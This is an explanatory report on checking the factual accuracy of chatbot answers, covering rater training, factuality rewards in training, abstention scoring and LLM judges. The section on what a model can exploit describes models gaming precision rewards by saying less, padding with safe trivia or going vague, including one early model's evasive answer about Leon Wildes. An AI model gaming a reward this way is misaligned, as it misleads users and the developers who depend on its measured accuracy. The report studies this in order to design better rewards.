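In *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) found that searching online for evidence can make people more likely to believe false news. In the first of five experiments, 3,006 Americans judged popular news articles within two days of publication. The researchers encouraged half of them to search online first. Six professional fact-checkers assessed the articles at the same time, and their most common verdict served as the correct answer. Searching raised the share of people who believed a false or misleading article from roughly 30% to 36%.

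In the second experiment, people judged an article, searched, and judged it again. Of those who had correctly rejected a false article, 17.6% changed their answer to "true", while only 5.8% of those who had believed it changed to "false". The effect was about the same when other people judged the same articles several months later, when more fact-checks should have been available.

The last experiment recorded what people saw on Google. Searching made people more likely to believe a false article if at least a tenth of their results came from unreliable news sites, but not if all their results came from highly rated sites. The researchers didn't assign people to good or bad results, so other differences between the two groups may have contributed.

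Whether a search returned unreliable sites depended heavily on its wording. When people pasted in a false article's headline or web address, 77% of searches returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches. One article claimed that America faced an "engineered famine". Searches that included "engineered" before "famine" returned an unreliable site 63% of the time, while searches for "famine" without "engineered" never did.

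Searching can also help. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people found misleading videos less credible after searching online. The study was much smaller than the five experiments, but its result fits the idea that the effect of searching depends on what people find.

The results of Allen and colleagues and Aslett and colleagues seem to conflict, since people who did no research came close to the professionals in the first study, while people who did research believed more falsehoods in the second. Part of the explanation is that averaging removes mistakes that differ from person to person, but searching can lead everyone to the same mistake. Suppose 30% of people wrongly accept a false claim. If their mistakes are unrelated, the majority of an 11-person panel will be wrong only about 8% of the time. But if all eleven search for the same phrase and trust the same unreliable site,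 the panel is hardly better than one person.

The two studies also measured accuracy differently. Allen and colleagues used a correlation, which depends mainly on whether the crowd puts articles in the right order, so it would hardly change if people became slightly more trusting of every article. Aslett and colleagues' first experiment measured belief in true and false articles separately, and searching raised it by 7.2 percentage points for true articles and 5.7 for false ones. If raters who have to label each claim "supported" or "refuted" became more trusting in this way, they would label more false claims "supported".

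Raters of AI answers need to search because intuition isn't enough to check facts such as when a tram network opened. However, they can avoid pasting the chatbot's sentence into the search box. A model with web access may have taken an unusual phrase from an unreliable page, and searching for that phrase is likely to lead the rater back to the same page.

### Teaching people to search well

Lateral reading, which means leaving a website to find out who is behind it, is the best-tested skill to teach. *Judging a text by its author* (Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner, 2025) combined 64 controlled studies of lessons in judging sources. The lessons raised scores by 0.42 standard deviations on average, enough to move a typical person ahead of about 66% of those without lessons. Lateral reading had the largest effects of the four approaches compared. Lessons also worked better when they used the open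 internet.

The results varied widely. Fendt and colleagues estimate that a new study could find anything from a small negative effect to a very large positive one (−0.33 to 1.17 standard deviations). The gains also may not last. *Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions* tested a lesson in lateral reading and a lesson in searching for evidence about a claim in a trial with 2,666 German adults. Both lessons brought small improvements, some of which could have been due to chance. Two weeks later, the group without a lesson had improved as well, and the researchers could no longer detect a difference between the groups. Uppsala University's *Source criticism in school requires more than isolated interventions* (2025) reports that short lessons had no long-term effect on 459 Swedish secondary school students.

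These studies tested students and the general public. Raters might retain more, because they would use the skill every working day and could get feedback on it. On this evidence, though, a single training video is unlikely to help much, and repeated practice on live websites is more likely to work.

### What changed when experts could revise their labels

DeepFact tested people who had both subject knowledge and a reason to be careful. They checked "deep research" reports, which are long answers that an AI agent writes by finding and combining sources. PhD students in five fields, from public health to control theory, wrote questions about topics they had published on. Each then chose the three reports they felt most confident checking. They earned about $30 an hour and had to pass hidden tests to receive full pay.

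Of the 621 claims that the students checked, 143 were hidden tests with known answers. The researchers had made 120 of these by introducing an error into a real sentence from a report, for instance by reversing cause and effect or dropping a qualification. The other 23 were correct.

Working alone, the experts judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly, although they had reported high confidence. Someone who rejected every claim would have scored 84%. These figures imply that the experts caught between 53% and 73% of the inserted errors.

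The experts then did three more rounds. In each round, an AI agent checked the same claims and gave its verdicts and reasons. When a verdict differed from the existing label, the expert compared the reasons for each and decided whether to change the label. The researchers told the experts that both the agents' verdicts and the experts' own earlier labels contained mistakes.

| Round | AI agent | Accuracy on hidden claims | Claims needing an expert's attention | Share of expert time |
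|---|---|---|---|---|
| First labels | None | 60.8% | 621 | 65.5% |
| First revision | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 80.4% | 361 | 21.1% |
| Second revision | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 85.3% | 247 | 7.7% |
| Third revision | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 90.9% | 182 | 5.7% |

The experts followed the agent selectively. In the first revision, the agent was right on 73% of the hidden claims, and the experts were right on 80% after revising. They changed their answer in 32 of the 40 cases where they had been wrong and the agent was right, and kept it in 19 of the 23 cases where they had been right and the agent was wrong.

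OpenAI's dismissed contractors also used AI, but DeepFact's experts had to record their own verdicts before choosing between two written arguments. A developer that allows raters to use AI should require the same order, so that it has an independent human judgement to compare with the model's.

The study had no group of experts who took a second look without an agent's help, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the agents and how much from spending more time on the claims. The results also rest on only about five people, since there were fifteen reports and each person had three. And the inserted errors may be easier or harder to spot than the ones models make on their own.

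DeepFact's procedure resembles a newsroom's corrections policy, since both begin with an objection backed by evidence. PolitiFact corrects only the affected article, but Huang and colleagues release a new version of the dataset with a list of changes. One revised label can alter the score of every model tested on the dataset, so models' scores are comparable only if they come from the same version.

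Readers can object to any fact-check, but in DeepFact a label is rechecked only when an agent disagrees with it. After the first revision, 16 hidden claims still had the wrong label because the expert and the agent made the same mistake. Labels may also drift towards the agents' way of reasoning. To guard against this, Huang and colleagues plan to have experts review the labels again once revisions have changed more than 5% of them. Rechecking a random sample of unchallenged labels would also help find shared mistakes.

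### Do professionals bring their own slant?

Allen and colleagues cite a Poynter study in which 70% of Republicans and half of all Americans said fact-checkers were biased. In their own study, Democrats' ratings agreed with the fact-checkers' more closely than Republicans' did. This could mean that the fact-checkers leaned towards the Democrats or that the Democrats in the sample were better at the task. The study can't show which, because it used the fact-checkers' ratings as the standard.

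The balanced crowd, which had equal numbers from both parties, gives better evidence on whether the fact-checkers shared a political bias. It agreed with them as well on political articles as on others, but should have agreed less on the political ones if the fact-checkers had shared a strong slant. The fact-checkers also agreed with one another less on political articles (a correlation of 0.56, against 0.69 for the rest), which is hard to explain if they shared a strong slant. This is good evidence against a large shared bias, though a small one, or one confined to a few subjects, could have gone unnoticed.

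Training can also introduce political bias. Allen and colleagues chose not to pay the crowd for matching the fact-checkers, because that would have exposed the crowd to the same accusation of bias as the fact-checkers. A developer who pays raters according to their results on hidden tests faces this problem if the correct answers are one outlet's verdicts on disputed political claims, because raters will learn to give that outlet's verdicts. It is safer to test raters with errors inserted into well-documented statements. For political claims, the developer can also hire raters with different politics and look for claims on which the groups consistently disagree. There is little reason to pay for a politically balanced panel to check nonpolitical claims, such as the dose of a medicine.

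### A training protocol

No study cited here has tested a complete training programme for raters, and the evidence is stronger for some steps than for others. A developer who can't do all seven steps should start with the hidden test items, because they show whether the other steps are working.

1. **Write definitions with borderline examples.** The annotators in *FECT* agreed much more once they had a written guideline. The EBU also briefed its journalists but published no agreement figure.

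2. **Run a calibration round.** All new raters grade the same 20 or so answers, then discuss the ones that divided them. Allen and colleagues did this with their fact-checkers. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) used a trial round to select people. For each language, 15 candidates judged how certain 15 model answers sounded, and the researchers chose their annotators from the six most accurate. Neither study compared its raters with people who had skipped the trial. There is some evidence for selection, since Allen and colleagues needed only about half as many people to match the fact-checkers' agreement when they used those with more political knowledge or a stronger habit of analytical thinking.

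3. **Require an evidence trail.** The rater records the search terms, the link, the exact passage and a short reason. DeepFact's revisions depended on written reasons. When Huang and colleagues re-examined two older datasets without them, they often couldn't settle who was right. No experiment among these studies shows that keeping a trail makes the first verdict more accurate.

4. **Mix in hidden test items.** DeepFact is the best support for this step, because without hidden claims the researchers would have had only the experts' misplaced confidence to go on. The items should include true claims as well as false ones, with a separate score for each, so that a rater can't do well by rejecting everything. Some false claims should appear in both a hesitant and a confident version, given to different raters, to measure the effect of tone. Fifty items are enough to spot a very poor rater but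 not to rank good ones, since a score of 80% would have a margin of about 11 points either way.

5. **Give a second reader the serious errors and a random sample of passes.** The second reader shouldn't know which are which. In *Beyond Belief* (2026), two people graded 60 chatbot replies and disagreed on 18. A third person then graded 20 replies. Ten were ones on which the first grader had differed from an automated grader, and the other ten were ones on which the two people had agreed. The third grader didn't know about the mixture and so couldn't assume that every grade was in dispute. None of these studies measured how many errors a second reader catches.

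6. **Provide an escalation route.** Raters need to be able to pass a claim to a specialist without losing pay. In DeepFact's pilot, PhD-level annotators worked more slowly and made more mistakes when a report strayed even slightly from their specialism, and second annotators in that position often deferred to the first. These are the researchers' observations, without figures, and nobody in these studies tested an escalation route.

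7. **Keep a log of corrected labels.** Each entry gives the old label, the new one, the evidence and the date. DeepFact supports revising labels, and a further analysis suggests that a developer needn't investigate every challenge. Reviewing a random three-quarters of the disagreements in each round brought accuracy on the hidden claims to 89.5%, almost as high as reviewing them all, while reviewing a quarter brought it to only 76.2%. Supervisors could also use the log to find mistakes that keep recurring and add them to the borderline examples in the first step, though no study here has tried this.

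## Turning verdicts into a training signal

A developer can use the verdicts on a model's answers to train it. Each verdict feeds into a reward, and training makes the kinds of answers that score well more likely. These include answers that score well for the wrong reasons, such as answers that leave out every difficult fact.

### How grades enter training

Many developers start with raters' preferences. A rater reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. The developer can then train a second model, called a reward model, to predict these choices, and use its predictions as rewards to train the chatbot. Another method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), skips the reward model and adjusts the chatbot directly so that the chosen answers become more likely and the rejected ones less likely.

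Raters' preferences are a poor measure of factual accuracy because confident wording can hide errors from raters, as it did in Hosking and colleagues' experiment. A model trained on such preferences could learn to sound authoritative without becoming more accurate.

Claim-level scoring avoids this by checking the facts separately. Software scores several answers to the same question and marks the one with the highest factual precision as preferred. Tian and colleagues used such preference pairs to fine-tune language models for factuality in 2023, and Lin and colleagues did similar work in 2024.

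A developer can also write a rubric for each question, listing what a good answer should contain and how much each item matters. An LLM judge marks each item as present or absent. In the usual version, according to *Eat Your Precision* (2026), the reward is a simple fraction:

rubric reward = total weight of the items present ÷ total weight of all items

All three methods grade answers that the model wrote itself. Several studies have found that training a model on facts it doesn't already know can make it invent more, so fact-checkers' verdicts on the model's own answers may be more useful for training than their corrected text.

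### One method, step by step

In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) trained a small Meta model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to reason in writing before it answers. Reasoning models were very good at mathematics and programming but often worse on facts than models that answer without long reasoning. Across six sets of questions, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 averaged 44.7% factual precision, compared with 55.0% for the non-reasoning model DeepSeek-V3.

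The training went as follows:

1. **Write the questions.** Another model generated 7,000 questions that resembled real chatbot queries but needed factual knowledge to answer.
2. **Train on good examples.** For 3,000 of the questions, Llama wrote ten answers each. VeriScore, the claim-checking software described earlier, scored them, and the researchers trained Llama on the most precise answer to each question.
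3. **Generate and check new answers.** For the other questions, Llama wrote four answers each. A faster version of VeriScore checked their claims against Google results in under five seconds per answer, instead of two minutes.
4. **Calculate each answer's reward.** The formula appears below.
5. **Compare each answer with the other three.** A method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. Answers above the average become more likely, and answers below it become less likely.

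The reward has three parts:

reward = F ÷ (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × R

F is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims, so the first part is close to factual precision. The second part rewards detail. R is 1 if an LLM judge prefers the answer to one from a reference model and 0 otherwise, which is meant to reward relevance and general quality. λ and μ are the weights on detail and relevance. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

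For their main model, Chen and colleagues set λ to 0 and μ to 0.1. Here is how that formula would treat four invented answers to one question:

| Answer | Supported claims | Judge prefers it? | Reward | Difference from average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant and fairly accurate | 16 of 20 | Yes | 0.86 | +0.05 |
| Relevant, long and careless | 24 of 40 | Yes | 0.69 | −0.13 |
| Very short | 4 of 4 | No | 0.80 | −0.01 |
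| Accurate but mostly off the subject | 28 of 30 | No | 0.90 | +0.09 |

The off-topic answer wins because the judge's approval adds only 0.1, as much as about ten percentage points of precision. A larger μ would make the first answer win, but it would also give more influence to a judge that doesn't check the claims.

In practice, the small bonus worked fairly well. The researchers tested each version of the model on the six sets of questions, with GPT-4o judging whether its answers were better than the original model's:

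| Version | Factual precision | Supported claims per answer | Share of answers preferred to the original's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | |
| Trained on good examples | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| Good examples, then DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| Good examples, then GRPO | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

DPO and GRPO produced almost the same precision, but GPT-4o preferred 54.4% of the GRPO answers and only 37.8% of the DPO answers. The comparison is unfair because the researchers chose the DPO pairs for precision alone, while the GRPO reward also included the judge's preference. When they ran GRPO with precision as the only reward, GPT-4o preferred 43.5% of the answers, so most of the gap seems to come from rewarding relevance.

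Even the best version left nearly a third of its claims unsupported. Software did all the grading because the researchers considered human checking too expensive. They used one model to grade during training and another for testing, which makes it less likely that Llama merely learned the quirks of one grader. But mistakes common to both graders could still have inflated the results.

### What a model can exploit

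The easiest way to exploit precision is to say less, since an answer with one correct fact and no errors scores the same 100% as an answer with fifty. Training on the most precise examples cut the number of supported claims per answer from 23.5 to 17.5. For DPO, Chen and colleagues paired only answers whose lengths differed by no more than about 10%. The more accurate answer is often the shorter one, so the model could otherwise learn to prefer short answers.

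Rewarding precision also encourages safe trivia. Under the first part of Chen and colleagues' formula, adding a claim raises the expected reward whenever the claim's chance of being supported is higher than the answer's current score. Suppose 16 of an answer's 19 claims are supported, which gives a score of 16 ÷ 20, or 0.80. Adding a direct reply to the user's question with a 70% chance of being right would lower the expected score slightly, to 16.7 ÷ 21, or about 0.795. Adding that Paris is in France instead would raise it to 17 ÷ 21, or about 0.810.

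An early version of the model did something similar. When the researchers asked it who Leon Wildes was, it wrote that Wildes was an immigration attorney and that details of his work weren't readily available, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The answer had high precision and plenty of detail, but contained almost no information about Wildes.

Chen and colleagues then tried different combinations of rewards:

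| What the reward included | Factual precision | Supported claims per answer | Share of answers preferred to the original's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, with little weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, with more weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

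Rewarding detail to discourage short answers made the padding worse when there was no reward for relevance. A developer who looked only at precision and detail would have picked the second version, whose answers did worst when GPT-4o judged them.

Precision alone didn't make answers shorter in this test. One likely reason is the extra 1 in the formula's denominator, which the researchers added to avoid dividing by zero. With it, an answer with 4 supported claims out of 4 scores only 0.80, while one with 40 out of 40 scores 0.98.

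Vagueness is harder to detect. "The trams opened in 1998" and "the trams opened in the late twentieth century" each count as one claim, but the second is much more likely to be true. Chen and colleagues counted supported claims, so their counts don't measure whether the model became vaguer, although the judge may have marked down some vague answers. A rubric that required the year would catch the vagueness in the second statement.

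Rubrics have the opposite weakness, because a reward for coverage doesn't penalise anything the model adds. If a rubric lists five equally important facts, an answer that contains all five gets full marks even if it also makes ten false or unnecessary statements. *Eat Your Precision* adds a second score, the share of statements that are both correct and necessary, and combines the two with a weighted harmonic mean. In this example the second score is 5 ÷ 15, or 33%, and with equal weights the reward falls from 1 to 0.5. Even true statements lower the reward if they are unnecessary.

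Researchers have tried other ways to score long answers during training. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has an LLM judge compare the answer with a reference and deduct points if it is padded or irrelevant. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rewards the model for making true statements and for covering a checklist of facts. The checklist draws on verified facts that the original model could already express, so the reward shouldn't push the model to guess at things it never knew. This method also avoids slow web searches during training.

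### When it pays to say "I don't know"

Some questions have one short answer, and the model either knows it or doesn't. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which DeepSeek-V3 was asked for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to respond only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

Kalai and colleagues, three of whom work at OpenAI, argue that such errors begin in pretraining, when a model learns to imitate a large collection of text. A person's name gives no clue to their birthday, so the model can't work out a date it has barely seen. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the theory predicts that the model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining, even if the text contains no errors.

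Later training could teach the model to abstain, but most tests reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests of AI models and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while abstaining earns nothing.

Penalising wrong answers changes this. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses k points, and abstaining earns 0. If the model's chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is:

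expected score = p − k × (1 − p)

Answering is worthwhile only if this is above zero, which means p must be greater than k ÷ (1 + k):

| Penalty for a wrong answer (k) | Answer only if the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

(Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but their own formula gives 3.)

The penalty can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose both answer the same 60 of 100 questions correctly. On the other 40, the first model abstains, while the second guesses and gets 10 right and 30 wrong. Without a penalty, the second model wins by 70 points to 60. With k set to 3, the first model still has 60 points and the second has −20.

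Kalai and colleagues want test instructions to state the threshold, for example by telling the model to answer only if it is more than 75% confident. The right threshold depends on the use, since a wrong answer in a pub quiz does less harm than a wrong dose of medicine. Stating it lets a model adjust how cautiously it answers instead of guessing how much caution the grading rewards. They also want these rules in the main tests that companies compete on, because another specialised hallucination test would have little influence if the main tests still rewarded guessing.

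The rule works only if the model's confidence is roughly accurate. A model that is 90% confident but right only 60% of the time will answer when k is 3, and lose 0.6 points per question on average. Using the score as a reward should help, because such answers would keep losing points and become less likely. The grader also has to recognise wrong answers. If it marks a fifth of them correct, a wrong answer loses 2.2 points on average instead of 3, and answering becomes worthwhile at about 69% confidence.

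A fact-checker's "unproven" verdict means that somebody looked and the available evidence didn't settle the question, whereas a model that abstains with "I don't know" lacks an answer that may be easy to look up. If a user asks whether a herb prevents migraines and nobody has run a decent trial, "there is no good evidence either way" is a correct answer and should earn the full point. Giving it 0 would encourage the model to pick a side whenever its confidence was high enough.

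The reward also needs a rule for claims that the grader can't settle. Chen and colleagues' reward treats them like false ones, which discourages invention but also discourages true facts that are hard to find online. Without a penalty, however, a model could fill its answers with details that nobody can check. A developer could choose a smaller penalty, such as −1 for an unsettled claim, compared with −3 for a refuted one and +1 for a supported one. When a detail is so obscure that the grader will either find support for it or find nothing, including it would then raise the expected reward only if support is more likely than not.

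### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is a test of factual recall in fields such as law, health and business, run by a firm that compares AI models. It reports a hallucination rate, which is really a guessing rate:

guessing rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + abstentions)

The formula excludes correct answers, so a rate of 50% means the model answered wrongly on half of the questions it didn't get right, not on half of all questions.

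In November 2026, Artificial Analysis reported the rate as 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). Its October figures were 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). OpenAI's researchers had explained a year before why models guess, but its rate rose from 50% for the earlier GPT-6 Astra to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

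The firm's main score for this test subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of correct ones, which is the abstention rule with k set to 1. The October figures also make it possible to estimate how three of the models would have scored with heavier penalties:

| Model | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Score with k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | About 65% | About 17% | 48 | About 13 | About −90 |
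| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | About 5% | 54 | About 44 | About 16 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | About 2% | 46 | About 42 | About 29 |

Which of the three models comes first depends on the scoring rule. Claude Opus 5.5 has the most correct answers, Carbon scores best when the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 or 3 points, and Argon scores best when it is 9. Any of the models might abstain more often if told the penalty was heavy, so the last two columns are only a rough guide.

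Comparing rates over time requires care because the test's questions can change. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave that model a rate of 15% in September. The firm then removed questions that had become too easy, so the drop to 4% doesn't show that the model improved. When the test was new, *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported a rate of 81% for GPT-5 at high effort, which answered 39% of the questions correctly. Only three leading models at the time had more correct answers than wrong ones.

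### Do people take more care when they expect to be checked?

Political fact-checkers can make false statements riskier for politicians, though they can't adjust a politician the way a developer adjusts a model. In *The Effect of Fact-checking on Elites*, Nyhan and Reifler (2014) tested whether that risk deters politicians from making false statements. Before the November 2012 election, they randomly divided 1,169 state legislators from nine American states into three groups. Each state had a local PolitiFact partner.

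One group received three letters between August and October. The letters mentioned the local PolitiFact partner, described how a bad rating could damage a legislator's reputation and chances of re-election, and included two examples of "Pants on Fire" verdicts. A second group received letters that said only that researchers were studying the accuracy of politicians' statements. The third group received no letters.

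The researchers then counted legislators who received a PolitiFact rating of Half True or worse, or had claims questioned in the news media. This happened to 5 legislators in the group that received the warning (1.3%) and 22 in the other two groups combined (2.8%). The letters about a study of accuracy made no significant difference, so the threat of fact-checking seems to have mattered more than knowing that somebody was watching.

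The evidence is suggestive but thin, since it rests on 27 legislators. The difference in PolitiFact ratings alone, 1.0% against 1.8%, could easily be due to chance. The combined measure had a p-value of 0.028, but the researchers tested only for a reduction. Testing for a change in either direction would give about 0.056, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. Public criticism is also an imperfect measure of accuracy, because fact-checkers never examine most of what state legislators say.

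Nyhan and Reifler looked for signs that the warned legislators had said less. They found no significant difference in news coverage, the number of pages on legislators' websites, or the chance of receiving any PolitiFact rating. But they acknowledge that legislators may have made fewer specific claims while talking just as much. A model rewarded only for precision can improve its score in the same way. Checks on both legislators and models therefore have to measure how many specific claims they make, as well as how often those claims are wrong.

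Training a model differs from warning a legislator in other ways. A warned legislator has to think about a future penalty and decide to be careful, while training changes a model whether or not it anticipates the grade. Many legislators also know when they are exaggerating, so a threat can make them stop. But a model that has learned a wrong date has to abstain, look the date up, or learn the right one, because being more honest won't prevent the mistake.

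Unchecked statements also affect legislators and models differently. A legislator whose false claim goes unnoticed still gets the political benefit, so rare checks are a weak deterrent. A developer can leave ungraded answers out of training, so that the model gets no reward for them. Grading only a random tenth of the answers would then give the model less to learn from, but wouldn't increase the reward for guessing. Legislators continue to face voters and reporters, but a released model's behaviour stays as training left it until the developer trains it again.

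### Training on fact-checkers' grades

None of the training studies described here used professional fact-checkers' grades or compared them with ordinary raters' grades. Their rewards came from claim-checking software and LLM judges. The studies show that factuality rewards can improve a model's measured precision, but not that professional grades would produce a better model than cheaper grades would.

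A developer could test this with a few thousand answers. Professional fact-checkers and ordinary raters would each grade the same answers with the same rubric, and the developer would train one copy of the model on each set of grades. Preference pairs would suit the experiment better than GRPO, which needs grades for new answers throughout training. A separate group of experts would then check both copies' answers to new questions for errors, omissions and vagueness, without knowing which copy wrote which answer.

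The developer could also train a third copy on grades the ordinary raters gave after following fact-checkers' evidence rules and calibration exercises. If this copy did as well as the one trained on professional grades, the developer could adopt fact-checkers' methods without hiring them. If the professionals' copy were still clearly better, their experience would be worth paying for.

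## Where checking by hand breaks down at scale

A few thousand answers is already a lot for people to check by hand, and a popular chatbot writes far more than a million a day. Chatbots also weaken four things that newsroom checking relies on: a text that stays the same, an author who can respond, readers who complain, and evidence that doesn't come from the speaker.

### What newsrooms can take for granted

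A reporter takes days to write an article, so a magazine's staff can roughly keep up with checking the claims it prints. A model can write a claim almost instantly, but a person still needs about as long as before to check it.

A fact-check of a politician's statement stays useful because other people repeat the statement. *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (Struß, Schellhammer and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard sequence of fact-checking tasks that includes a search for earlier fact-checks, since people keep repeating debunked claims in new words. But a chatbot writes its answer for one person and may give a different one the next day, as Full Fact's daily questions showed. The claims in Niwa and colleagues' dataset had no earlier verdicts to reuse, so the annotators checked each one from scratch. Their verdicts can also expire, because 21 of the 85 questions had answers that could change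 within a year and another 18 had answers that could change over a longer period.

A politician can explain what a statement was based on, and may avoid repeating it out of embarrassment. A model has no reputation to protect, though its developer does. Google and OpenAI both responded publicly when journalists and fact-checkers published their models' mistakes. Publicity can therefore push a company to lower its model's error rate, but nobody at the company can explain what a particular sentence was based on.

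Public statements also reach opponents and experts, while a chatbot's answer usually has one reader, who asked because they didn't know. Some users report mistakes, and OpenAI tests models on the conversations they flag, but those tests cover only mistakes that somebody noticed. A plausible wrong date is less likely to be included than an absurd one.

Finally, checkers need evidence that doesn't come from the speaker. Suppose a chatbot tells a travel writer that Norvale's trams opened in 1998, and the writer publishes the date. A rater who later checks the chatbot's answer may find the article and mark the date as supported. Fact-checkers already watch for this kind of circular sourcing, but here the original source is a private conversation that nobody can trace.

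### What it would cost

At the $7.50 per claim that Niwa and colleagues paid for three annotators, and with an average of 11.3 claims per answer, the totals are:

| | One answer | A million answers |
|---|---|---|
| Three annotators per claim | $85 | $85 million |
| One annotator per claim | $28 | $28 million |
| Working time with three annotators | 1.7 hours | 1.7 million hours |

The 1.7 million hours equal a year of full-time work for about 950 people. Shorter answers would cost less to check. In OpenAI's tests on prompts typical of ChatGPT use, answers averaged between 5.9 and 7.7 correct claims, depending on the model. Checking one of these answers, including its incorrect claims, would cost roughly $50 to $65.

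Thorough checking would cost more. The annotators spent only about three minutes on each claim because software had already collected up to ten web pages for them and they stopped reading once they could decide. They labelled 29% of the claims "not enough information", and longer research might have settled some of those.

These costs are a bigger problem for training a model than for measuring its error rate. A developer can estimate the error rate from a sample, and checking 1,000 answers would cost about $85,000, which a large company can easily afford. Training requires a grade for every answer. In the GRPO experiment described earlier, checking the model's roughly 16,000 answers by hand would have cost about $1.4 million and taken 27,000 working hours, and any new answers would have needed checking too.

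### Using a model as the judge

The best-known claim that software could replace human raters came with SAFE in 2024. Its developers, mostly at Google DeepMind, ran it on about 16,000 facts that people had already labelled for *FActScore*, and it agreed with 72% of the labels. They then reviewed 100 of the disagreements themselves and judged SAFE right in 76. An early version of their paper called this "superhuman" performance.

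The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that outperforming poorly paid crowd workers doesn't make a system better than a professional fact-checker. The published version of the paper claims only that SAFE can outperform crowd workers. The crowd workers had used Wikipedia while SAFE could search Google, so some of SAFE's wins may be due to better evidence. The researchers also reviewed only disagreements, so facts that SAFE and the human labels both got wrong counted towards the 72%.

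Developers now routinely rely on LLM judges but publish little evidence of how well they work. In August 2025, OpenAI reported 75% agreement between its GPT-5 grader and people, which is still the latest such figure in the hallucination sections of the OpenAI system cards discussed here. *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which introduced GPT-5.2 that December, gives none, and neither do *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) or the GPT-6 Astra card. Forum AI's judges for NewsBench had 86% agreement with experts, but Forum AI had tuned the judges to match those experts.

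The 75% agreement rate is also hard to reconcile with how few claims OpenAI's grader marked as incorrect, from 4.5% for GPT-5's reasoning version to 12.9% for GPT-4o. If people had judged an ordinary sample of those claims, the ones the grader flagged could account for at most 12.9 of the 25 percentage points of disagreement. The other 12 or so points would have to come from claims that people marked wrong and the grader passed, yet OpenAI's own review found the grader better than people at spotting errors. The sample may have contained an unusually large share of flagged claims, in which case the 75% doesn't describe how the grader handles typical ones.

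Graders also need to be validated when measured error rates are very low. With web browsing, GPT-5.2's reasoning version had a measured error rate below 1% in each of five areas, including law, finance and news. The grader flagged fewer than about 1% of the claims in total, so it can't have wrongly flagged more than that, but it could have missed any number of errors. If it caught only a third of them, the real rate could be as high as 3%.

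In OpenAI's published o3 procedure, the grader received each batch of claims along with the original question and the whole answer. The effect of this context is worth testing, because the same context misled small models in Niwa and colleagues' tests. It also lowered GPT-5.1's macro-F1 from 0.776 to 0.714, even though the model had the passage that settled each claim.

### Mistakes the judge and the model share

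A judge model can agree with experts on nearly every claim and still miss the errors that matter most for training. Language models learn from much of the same text, so a judge may mark a popular misconception as correct when the model it grades repeats it. Such errors may be only a small share of all claims, in which case missing them barely lowers the overall agreement rate.

Suppose a model makes 1,000 claims, of which 100 are false. Eighty are ordinary mistakes, and the judge catches 90% of those. The other 20 are misconceptions that the judge shares, and it catches none. It also wrongly flags 2% of true claims. The developer then trains the model on the judge's verdicts, which removes most of the ordinary mistakes but leaves the misconceptions:

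| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| True claims | 900 | 970 |
| Ordinary mistakes | 80 | 10 |
| Shared misconceptions | 20 | 20 |
| Errors the judge catches | 72 of 100 | 9 of 30 |
| Agreement with experts who label every claim correctly | 95.4% | 96.0% |

The model has improved, and the judge agrees with the experts slightly more often than before. But the judge now catches only 30% of the errors, down from 72%, and further training on its verdicts won't remove the errors it misses.

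In this example the experts know the right answers, but real experts may have read the same mistaken web pages as the judge, and the DeepFact specialists made many mistakes when they worked alone. Some of the experts who validate a judge should therefore start from primary records, without seeing the judge's verdict or search results. They should also check many of the claims that the judge passed, because reviewing only the claims it flagged can't uncover a shared misconception.

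### Automatic fact-check articles

Verdicts are hard to review without explanations, so one expert could supervise far more of them if software explained them as well as fact-checkers do. In *Can LLMs Automate Fact-Checking Article Writing?*, Sahnan, Corney and colleagues (2026) built the QRAFT system to see how close models were to writing a publishable fact-check. People supply the claim, the verdict and the evidence. One AI agent takes notes on the evidence and plans an outline, another writes a draft, and a third edits it by asking the writing agent ten questions and then suggesting changes. The review can repeat up to five times. Each article costs about six cents to produce.

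Professional fact-checkers compared QRAFT's articles on 12 climate claims with articles by experts and two other AI systems. They didn't know who or what had written each one, and scored them from 1 to 5:

| Writer | Easy to understand | Presents evidence well | Publishable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 4.66 | 4.79 | 4.83 |
| QRAFT | 4.16 | 3.45 | 3.25 |
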